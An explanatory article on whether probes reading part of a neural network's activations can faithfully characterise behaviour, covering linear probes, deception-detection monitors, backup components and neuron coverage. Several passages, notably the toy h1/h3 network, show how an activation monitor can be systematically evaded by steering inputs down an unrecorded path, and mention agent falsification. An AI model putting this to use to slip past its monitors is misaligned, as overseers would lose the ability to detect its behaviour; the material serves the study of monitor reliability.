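# Whether probing a subset of neural network activations faithfully characterises model behaviour

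## Activations, probes and what a recording leaves out

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Its weights, the multipliers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations every time it runs. A complete copy of those activations would in principle account for everything the network outputs, but hardly anyone works with one. Researchers who study these systems, and developers who monitor them, record a small part and try to tell from it what the network is doing or is about to do. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from recorded activations. The label names a behaviour, meaning a stated property of what the model outputs or does, such as refusing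 a request, lying, or obeying an instruction that someone has planted in a document. The dispute is over how much anyone can conclude from such a partial recording.

### Layers, units and silence

The network computes in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. Each position in the new list is a unit, often called a "neuron". To get a unit's activation, the network multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function between them, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

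Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give a total of −1.1, and inputs of 0.2 and 3 give −3.1, so the activation is 0 in both cases. Someone who records this unit only after the ReLU cannot tell those last two pairs of inputs apart.

A recorded variable is active if its value is above a stated threshold and silent otherwise. For ReLU, the natural threshold is zero. Many newer models use other activation functions, such as the gated variant SwiGLU in Llama 3, whose outputs are seldom exactly zero, so researchers must choose a threshold before calling a unit silent.

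### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer converts each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

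Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text by computing, at each position, a weighted sum of vectors derived from other positions. The weights depend on how well the contents of the positions match. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask blocks every later position, so the activations at token 40 cannot depend on token 41. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP) then processes each position separately and contains the units that apply ReLU or a similar function.

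What ties the layers together is the residual stream, a running vector kept for each token position. A layer reads from the stream and adds its result back:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part reads the stream after attention has added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever one layer adds stays until another layer cancels it. This makes the stream an attractive place to record, since one reading includes the accumulated output of many layers.

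Rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every weight matrix that touches it to match, would not change anything the model does, so no single coordinate has a special standing. The feed-forward units do, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. Researchers therefore tend to read the stream along a direction, which means taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. They also use directions because models seem to store more features than they have units, an idea known as superposition.

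According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream in large models can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. A model with 50 layers and a stream of 10,000 numbers would compute 2.5 million activations per token, counting only the stream and the feed-forward units, or 2.5 billion over a text of a thousand tokens. A recording of the stream at one layer and one token would hold 10,000 of these, or four in every million.

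### Building a linear probe

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) sets out its parts: a trained model, its activations at some layer, a property to predict, and a dataset of inputs labelled with that property. The experimenter runs the model on the labelled inputs, stores the activations, h, and fits a classifier to them.

 The model's own weights do not change.

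A linear probe is the simplest such classifier. It has a list of weights w, one for each recorded activation, and a bias b. For a new input with activations h, it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. It flags the input if the resulting score, w·h + b, passes a threshold.

Suppose a layer has only three units, and an experimenter has four labelled requests, two that the model refused and two that it answered.

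| Request | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | refused | 0.415 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | refused | 0.195 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | answered | −0.315 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | answered | −0.295 |

The activations average (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) over the refusals and (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) over the answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (0.6, −0.5, 0). A bias of −0.075 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. The last column is calculated from w and this bias. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies all four requests correctly. A fifth request with activations (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) scores 0.36 − 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.035, so it narrowly triggers an alarm at a threshold of zero but doesn't at 0.1.

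Unit 3 had the same average for both groups, so its weight in the probe is zero. Its activation on the fifth request could be 0 or 90 without changing the score, even though the experimenter recorded it.

One common way to fit w is to subtract averages. Another is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, fits its probe both ways. The two methods can give different directions from the same recordings.

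A probe trained on thousands of units and a few hundred examples can also fit its labels by chance, so experimenters score it on held-out examples. Belinkov describes a further control, which is to train the probe on random labels. If it learns these nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy comes largely from memorisation and is weak evidence about the activations.

### Scoring a probe

Two rates describe a probe's performance at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases, where the behaviour is present, that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

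To compare probes without choosing a threshold, most papers report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four negative cases score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the positive case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.4, the probe has a true-positive rate of two thirds and a false-positive rate of one quarter.

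AUROC covers every threshold, including lenient ones that would set off too many false alarms to be practical, so a probe with a very high AUROC can still miss many cases at a usable threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using language-model agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. At a threshold that sets off false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the runs that contain falsification; at 1%, it catches 18.9%.

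The false-positive rate matters even more when the behaviour is rare. If 100 conversations in 100,000 contain the behaviour, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 50 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

### How a recording is partial

The recorded set, meaning the activations that an observer reads or stores, can fall short of the whole in several ways at once.

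Most obviously, a recording can leave out layers. *Confidently Deceptive* reads one layer per model, in one case layer 48 of 64. The residual stream at that depth contains what the first 48 layers have added and not cancelled, and nothing from the remaining 16. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) instead fits a separate probe at every layer and reports the best. The study therefore covers more layers, but a monitor built on the best probe would still read only one.

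Within a layer, the observer may keep only some units, or only the score along one direction. That score won't show any change in the activations that leaves the weighted sum the same, as with unit 3 above. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only way the model represents refusal. They also warn that a probe's failure doesn't prove a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that probe cannot detect.

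A recording also depends on the token at which it is taken. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* records at the last token of the response, on the grounds that the model has by then committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. Attention may or may not have carried the relevant information forward to that position. A recording at the end of the prompt comes early enough to stop an answer, but the causal mask prevents it from reflecting anything the model goes on to write. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes a signal confined to a few of them. For example, a reading of 10 at one token and 0 at the other 999 averages to 0.01. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the largest component of such averages tracked the length of the response.

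When an agent works for hours, calling tools and reading their results, an observer must also choose when to take readings. The agent may produce hundreds of responses, and an observer who checks only every tenth, or only the last, can miss the step where something went wrong. Even with a reading from every response, the observer must decide how to combine them, because a deception may build up over many steps, none of which stands out alone.

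The last gap is that activations exist only for inputs someone has run. Even a complete recording of the model's activations on ten thousand test prompts would include none from any other prompt. Belinkov notes that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for the task it represents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to these methods, gives the example of a probe for cats. Researchers average the activations over the cat-related contexts they thought of, but the model may represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor along different directions.

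### Four meanings of "faithfully characterises"

Calling a recording faithful to a model's behaviour can mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the recording predicts behaviour on inputs resembling the examples used to build the probe. A high AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset supports only this claim. It can be true even if the other claims are false, because the prediction may rely on an accident of the dataset. For example, if the deceptive examples all happen to be longer than the honest ones, a probe for length will look like a probe for deception.

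A stronger claim is that the probe still predicts accurately under distribution shift, when the inputs it is used on differ from those it was built on. A probe used as a monitor depends on this, because users' conversations will not match the training set. Yet a probe could be accurate on every new input and still track a by-product that does not cause the behaviour, just as a speedometer reading follows a car's speed without driving the wheels.

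A probe can show that activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the experimenter fits the probe after the model is trained, and fitting it does not test what the model does with the information. Experimenters can test this by intervening during a run. In ablation, they remove an activation or direction and look for a change in the output; in patching, they replace it with its value from another run and check whether the output changes accordingly. A positive result does not guarantee that the recorded activations predict the behaviour well, since the same behaviour may also arise by a route outside the recording. Some uses of probes do not require such a result, and Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can be valuable for detection without supporting any causal claim.

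Finally, the recording may add to what the text shows. Testing this means comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the same conversation but none of the activations. The baseline can be as simple as the logistic regression on weighted word counts in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, or as capable as a second language model reading the transcript. This claim is separate from the rest because a direction may predict refusals everywhere, and even cause them, without adding any information beyond the words "I can't help with that" in the transcript.

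## How the same readings can accompany different behaviour

A recording of some of a model's activations determines its behaviour over a set of inputs exactly when inputs that lead to different behaviour also produce different readings. If two inputs produce the same reading but different behaviour, any probe on those activations must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one. If no such pair exists, a table listing the correct behaviour for each reading would make no errors on those inputs, even if many of them share a reading.

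Real recordings seldom pass so strict a test, so it helps to have a version that measures how badly they fail:

least possible error = average of 1 − max P(b | S)

Here P(b | S) is the probability of behaviour b given the reading S. The best possible probe guesses the most common behaviour for each reading. If the model refuses on 90% of the inputs that produce some reading, even this probe errs on the other 10%. The lowest possible overall error is the average of these error rates, weighted by how often each reading occurs. Recording more information can lower this limit, but a better classifier or more training data cannot.

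### Whole layers and single tokens

In a simple feed-forward network, each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer. If two inputs produce identical activations across a whole layer, the activations in every later layer and the output will also be identical. Identical readings of a whole layer therefore cannot accompany different behaviour of any kind.

Transformers complicate this because the residual stream runs past each feed-forward part. Recording every unit in that part would still miss whatever the stream carries around it. Recording the stream after some layer, at every token position, is enough to settle the probabilities for the next token. (It can't settle which token the system then picks at random.)

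Recording activations at a single token position can miss differences that later affect the output there. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that one position can affect the output at another only through an attention head, one of several attention units working in parallel within a layer. Two prompts might match at the recorded position but differ elsewhere, and a later head could then carry that difference to the recorded position and change the output.

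*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer's final state at the last token differs for every prompt, and that training does not undo this. GPT-2 meets all of these conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Taken literally, this means that the full vector at the last token determines everything the model does with a prompt, and the formula gives a minimum error of zero.

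That result is much less useful to a monitor than it sounds. A table of readings has no entries for prompts nobody has run, so a probe has to generalise from the prompts in its training set. The difference between two readings may also be too small or too complex for a simple probe to detect. Observers usually keep only a score or an on-off pattern, and many prompts can produce the same one.

The proof doesn't help with readings from earlier tokens either, because the causal mask prevents them from depending on later tokens. Suppose two prompts open with the same 40-token request to summarise a document, and one of the documents contains a planted instruction. The readings at token 40 are identical, so no probe there can distinguish the prompts.

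### A monitor that is right 99.995% of the time

A network small enough to check by hand shows what this can do to a monitor. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1)

The model acts if h1 + h3 is at least 0.5. A monitor records only h1 and raises an alarm when h1 is above zero.

| x1, x2, x3 | h1 | h3 | Model | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
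| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | does not act | correct |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | does not act | correct |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | does not act | correct |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | acts | correct |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | acts | misses it |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | acts | misses it |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | does not act | correct |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | acts | correct |

When x3 = 0, h1 is active exactly when the model acts, so the monitor makes no mistakes. Across all eight inputs, the model acts in four cases. h1 is active in two of them (110 and 111) and inactive in the other two (001 and 011).

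If all eight inputs are equally likely, h1 is zero on six of them, and the model acts on two of those six. The best guess when h1 is zero is "does not act", which is wrong a third of the time, so the least possible error is 6/8 × 1/3, or 25%. Recording x3 along with h1 halves this to 12.5%. Some error remains because 001 and 101 still give the same pair of readings, but the model acts only on 001. Recording h1 and h3 instead removes the error.

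Suppose x3 = 1 only once in 10,000 inputs, while x1 and x2 remain equally likely to be 0 or 1. The monitor fails when x3 = 1 and x1 = 0, which happens once in 20,000 inputs, so it is 99.995% accurate. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never seeing x3 = 1. The test results would then be perfect, and the tester would have no reason to suspect that h3 mattered.

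When x3 = 1, the same monitor catches one of the three cases in which the model acts. Anyone who learns about x3 can set x3 = 1 and x1 = 0 every time, so that the model acts on every input and the monitor never raises an alarm.

### What a run of clean tests can support

A thousand tests without a failure are still evidence that a monitor rarely fails. If a monitor fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand tests.

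For n = 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The bound is correct, since the true rate in the example is 0.005%, but a monitor used 100,000 times could fail 300 times and still be within it. Lowering the bound to 0.005% would take 60,000 clean tests.

The bound assumes that each test input is drawn independently from the same mix of inputs that the model will receive in use. If x3 = 1 in half of the real inputs instead of one in 10,000, the monitor fails on a quarter of them, and the earlier tests don't limit that failure rate. The bound also requires someone to check what the model did without relying on the monitor, so a test judged only by the monitor's reading cannot count as clean.

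### From "silent" to "absent"

When a monitor raises no alarm, its operator will want to reason that the variable is silent, so the behaviour is absent. That follows if four things hold:

1. The variable is necessary for the behaviour.
2. The threshold is right, so a reading below it means the variable is doing nothing that matters.
3. No other path through the network produces the behaviour.
4. The inputs are of the kind the testers tried.

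Another path to the behaviour would also make the variable unnecessary, so these two items on the list partly overlap, but they require different evidence. Testers check necessity by collecting cases of the behaviour and seeing whether the variable was active. They have to study the rest of the network to rule out other paths.

When checking whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, it is easy to test whether it is sufficient instead. The model always acts when h1 is active, so h1 is sufficient, but this does not show whether the model also acts when h1 is inactive. Testing necessity requires cases in which the model acted, and there may be few of these for rare behaviours. If testers collect 30 examples of deception and the variable is active in all 30, the 3/n bound still allows up to one in ten deceptions to occur without it. A variable can also suppress the behaviour, in which case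 its inactivity is a reason for more concern.

A monitor that ignores activations below a threshold can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and 20 units at 0.05 each feed into the same sum with weights of 1. The monitor treats all 20 as inactive, but together they contribute 1, twice what the small network above needs to act.

Researchers disagree about which measurement should be small for an attention head to count as inactive. A head can put nearly all its weight on one token and still add almost nothing if that token's value vector is close to zero. Earlier studies looked only at the weights. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also scores heads on their value vectors and outputs. It then tests each definition by zeroing all the supposedly inactive heads at once and measuring the model's performance on a real task.

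### Brain cells that seem unresponsive

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer, because many brain cells show no obvious response to the task an animal is performing. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (2019), Insanally, Carcea and colleagues trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard a 4 kHz tone and to hold back when they heard any other tone. They recorded 103 cells in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area called FR2.

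About 60% of the cells (64 auditory and 43 frontal) looked irrelevant because their firing rates, averaged over trials, neither changed with the tone nor ramped up or down during the trial.

The researchers then looked at the intervals between successive spikes instead of the averages. For each cell, they estimated how common each interval was on target and non-target trials. For a trial held out from these estimates, they started with a 50% probability for each kind of tone and updated it with every new interval. An average could miss the signal in one cell, for example, because intervals below 50 milliseconds pointed to a non-target tone, those between 50 and 100 to the target, and longer ones to a non-target.

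| Apparently unresponsive cells | Total | Carried information on the tone | Carried information on the rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 64 | 18 | 21 |
| Frontal area FR2 | 43 | 10 | 11 |

Between a quarter and a third of these cells carried significant information of one kind or the other. The rate among conventionally responsive cells was higher, roughly half to 70%, so the usual measure picks out the more informative cells, but the rest cannot be assumed to carry no information. A later study of mice during learning, *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, decoded the stimulus from 448 of the 1,327 cells recorded, counting responsive and unresponsive cells together.

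These cells all fired throughout, but the average was the wrong way to summarise their firing. This is most like probing when an observer averages the activation along a direction over a whole response and concludes from a flat result that nothing happened.

It is harder to say whether the rats used this information. Insanally and colleagues found that small groups of cells predicted the rats' mistakes better when more of the cells were apparently unresponsive, which suggests that the rats did use it but is only a correlation. They also impaired performance by injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into either brain area, but the drug suppresses the responsive cells too, so this can't isolate the contribution of the others. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, a later study using the same task, warns that experiments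 of this type are hard to control and interpret.

### Backup components

The clearest evidence that language models contain other paths to the same output comes from ablation. One would expect removing an important component to damage the output by at least as much as the component directly contributed, and possibly more, since later layers depend on it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) of the model's preferred answer.

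Ablating one attention layer usually lowered the model's score by less than that layer had contributed. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late feed-forward layers that had been suppressing the preferred answer now suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, but the repair was usually incomplete. Researchers had previously suspected that this repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, but this model was trained without it.

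A backup of this sort can be invisible in the intact model. For example, suppose a network's output is p + b + n, where p = 1 on every tested input, b = ReLU(1 − 2p), and n = ReLU(−1). On those inputs b and n are both 0, and removing either changes nothing. If p is removed, b becomes 1 while n stays at 0, so the output is unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can match in their activations, in their effect when removed alone, and in how sensitive the output is to them. Such measures therefore give no reason to record b rather than n.

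Gong and colleagues also studied a real case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The prompt was "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for the correct name. With them in place, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Without them, this lead fell only to 2.29, because eight known backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs, the lead dropped by a further 0.57.

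One method for finding backup heads measures how much the effect of ablating each candidate head grows once the primary heads are removed. It separated the eight backup heads from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. However, it requires knowing in advance which primary heads to remove. Across twelve further test cases, its scores also agreed only weakly with independent measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

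#### Do backups switch on?

The eight "backup" heads in the GPT-2 example were already contributing 0.57, so they were not quite spare parts that start working when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reject the idea of backup altogether in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that apparent repair comes from components that were already working and that an ablation only reveals an existing connection.

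They asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two feed-forward units carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from 1 (its natural value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). A spare part that switches on should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and only then respond. What they measured was close to a straight line:

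contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

The constant "own" is a component's contribution independent of the main signal, and γ is the strength and sign of its connection to that signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

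In this equation, a component can also look unimportant while its connection is strong. With own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 once the main signal is gone. An observer who sees only the zero contribution cannot tell this component from one that does nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question at one token, so it is too early to treat this as the general explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one mechanism is involved. In the small open model Pythia-410M, the researchers removed, one after another, ten retrieval heads, which fetch material from earlier in the text. As they did so, the net response of the backup heads grew, and the heads that hold down the score of a likely next token gradually stopped doing so, which also helps the answer. Blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup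 heads produced almost no backup response, so at least some of the repair must happen by a less direct route.

#### Does this matter in an unaltered model?

In all of these experiments, researchers disabled or altered the main path by hand, which users do not do. This proves that another path exists, but not that an ordinary prompt ever relies on it. McGrath and colleagues themselves found it odd that a model should be robust to damage it never encounters in use. The results undermine a claim that the behaviour must be absent whenever a monitor on the main path detects nothing, but they do not show how often the monitor would miss it.

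Unaltered runs provide better evidence that later layers undo earlier ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to add a vector pointing partly against the one added by the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for opposite ones. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a value of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The effect did not appear in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

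A probe that reads a layer's output may pick up a strong signal that the next layer partly removes. The behaviour may then not follow even though the variable is active, which can lead a monitor to raise a false alarm.

Other paths need not involve a separate component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe dormant directions, which are ordinarily inactive but change the output when activations are shifted along them. They found one in GPT-2 small, in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the name task above. They shifted the activations by patching, so this result also shows what the network can do under intervention, but not whether a normal prompt would cause the same shift.

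### Silent on one kind of text

The remaining premise, that the inputs resemble the tests, can fail without any intervention. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examines head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. The head is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero makes the model markedly worse at predicting the code but makes no real difference on Wikipedia text.

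This head is like x3 in the small network, except that code is much more common than one input in 10,000. A tester who used only Wikipedia passages would find the head inactive on all of them and could confirm by ablation that it had no effect there. Testing a million such passages would lower the bound on the rate of exceptions to 3 in a million, but only for Wikipedia passages.

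## Comparing on-off patterns with those seen in testing

A tester who used only Wikipedia passages could still have noticed that the code-related head never became active. Neuron coverage turns this kind of observation into a score. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *DeepXplore* by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests have run. For a set of tests and a threshold t:

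neuron coverage = units with an activation above t on at least one test ÷ all units

Code coverage is of little use here, because a network runs much the same code on every input. Pei and colleagues tried ten random inputs on each of fifteen networks. Those inputs ran every line of code, but neuron coverage never passed 34% (with t = 0.75, after rescaling activations to between 0 and 1). On three large photograph classifiers it was 1.5% or less. The full 10,000-image test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three small classifiers.

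When coverage is low, a tester can look for inputs that activate the silent neurons. In the small h1/h3 network, the monitor on h1 makes no errors in tests with x3 = 0, but neuron coverage on those tests is only 50% because h3 never activates. Adding the input 001 raises coverage to 100% and exposes the monitor's failure.

DeepXplore also searches for such inputs automatically. It starts from an ordinary input and picks a silent unit. It then alters the input step by step to raise that unit's activation and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. In one case, darkening a road image made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

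Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST three times with the coverage goal and three times without it, to see what coverage contributed. With the goal, coverage rose by only about one percentage point, and the altered images differed 7% to 30% more from their starting images. The search also found at least 10% fewer disagreements, which they accept because many disagreements are slight variations on one fault.

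### Finer measures

A unit counts towards neuron coverage after a single activation above the threshold, however many other values it can take. Later measures are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for several of them. Suppose a unit's activations ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and four tests produce activations of 0.5, 0.7, 9.2 and 12.

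| Measure | What it counts | Score for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0) | units that exceed the threshold | covered |
| k-multisection (k = 10) | equal sections of the training range that a test reaches | 2 of 10 |
| Boundary | regions below and above the training range that a test reaches | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation | units that exceed their training maximum | covered |
| Top-k | units that rank among the k most active in their layer | depends on the other units |

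These scores have built-in limits. A unit's output after a ReLU is never negative, so if its training minimum was 0, no test can reach the region below, and its boundary score cannot exceed one half. Each test reaches at most one section of a unit's range, so if the range is divided into 10,000 sections, a thousand tests cannot score above 10%. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that a single test always covers exactly k units per layer, so top-k coverage cannot rank individual tests.

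A stricter family of measures covers how units affect one another. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for safety-critical software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. In a network, the decision is a unit and the conditions are the units in the layer before it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes these measures as the state of the art among those based on a network's structure.

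For the small network's output, the rule requires three inputs: 000, 110 and 001. Going from 000 to 110 switches on h1 alone and makes the model act. Going from 000 to 001 switches on h3 alone and also makes the model act, but the h1 monitor misses this input.

### High coverage and thorough testing

Neuron coverage is too easy to max out with a few tests. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that Sun and colleagues came close to 100% on an MNIST classifier with 25 randomly selected images, but missed several kinds of incorrect behaviour. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) needed only two inputs to reach 100% on LeNet-1, the smallest of the DeepXplore digit classifiers, and still found faulty cases afterwards. They used a threshold of 0, and most of LeNet-1's units are active on most images. Pei and colleagues had used the stricter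 threshold and reached only 57.7% on the same type of network with 10,000 images.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of tests. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one test set, coverage of a 54-layer image classifier was 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9. At 0.9, coverage rose with depth among the small LeNet classifiers but fell with depth among the larger ResNet ones. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold and is a poor basis for comparing different designs.

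Even with a sensible threshold, tests can activate every unit and still miss combinations of units. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "red" and "nose" units are both active. A red car and an ordinary face would activate those units separately, so a tester could reach 100% neuron coverage without trying a red nose. Sekhon and Fleming propose counting the on-off combinations of three units, two in one layer and one in the next. When 550 generated tests were run on three networks that classify digits, average coverage was 98.5% for neurons and 31% for these combinations.

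In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each in three ways, adding adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) from a different attack each time. For all 100 models, they compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest alteration that could change a model's answer. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

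Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with robustness (τ between −0.16 and −0.29). At −0.29, ignoring ties, the model with higher coverage is the less robust one in nearly two thirds of pairs, so these results don't support treating high coverage as a sign of robustness.

Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on every model trained for a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the models. This comparison doesn't quite answer the question of a tester, who has one model and wants to know which tests to run. The retraining results come closer. Adding adversarial examples raised coverage by varying amounts, but larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness under any of the measures.

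Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they separated generated tests that raised coverage from those that did not. Models retrained on the two groups did not differs significantly in quality. Gradient-based attacks, which ignore coverage and change the input in the way that most increases the model's error, also uncovered more failures.

Supporters of coverage can still point to Yang and colleagues' finding that retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the failures exposed by coverage-guided tests. The result held even when Yang and colleagues restricted those tests to the kinds of alteration that gradient attacks can make, so the tests' use of rotated and blurred images does not fully explain it. A coverage-guided search may therefore be worth running even if its final score is not very informative. Pei and colleagues had warned that high coverage alone may not expose many errors,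 which is why they paired it with a search for disagreements. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) argues separately that structural criteria are likely to be used in certifying safety-critical systems.

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the use of coverage on transformer language models as largely unexplored. The threshold is likely to be a bigger problem for these models, because activations in many of them are seldom exactly zero.

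### Storing patterns for each output

Neuron coverage merges all the tests into one tally. It keeps no record of which units were active together, or of what the network did at the time. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep both and use them to check a network while it is running. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and select those it classifies correctly.
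2. For each of these, write down which units in one late ReLU layer are on (1) or off (0), and store the pattern under the image's class.
3. Enlarge each class's set by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. This count of differing places is the Hamming distance.
4. On a new image, note the class the network chooses and warn if the pattern is not in that class's set.

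The method relies on images of the same class producing similar patterns, and the DeepXplore experiments offer some support for this. In a digit classifier with 268 units, about 84 were active on a typical image. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active units, and two images of different digits shared 46. About 20 units therefore differed between images of the same digit, compared with about 75 for different digits. Exact matches across the whole network would be rare even for the same digit, which helps to explain why Cheng and colleagues monitor a single layer and allow some mismatch.

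In a layer of 40 units, each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance one and 780 at distance two. With γ = 2, one training image can therefore make 821 patterns acceptable. Cheng and colleagues raise γ until warnings on labelled validation images coincide reasonably often with errors.

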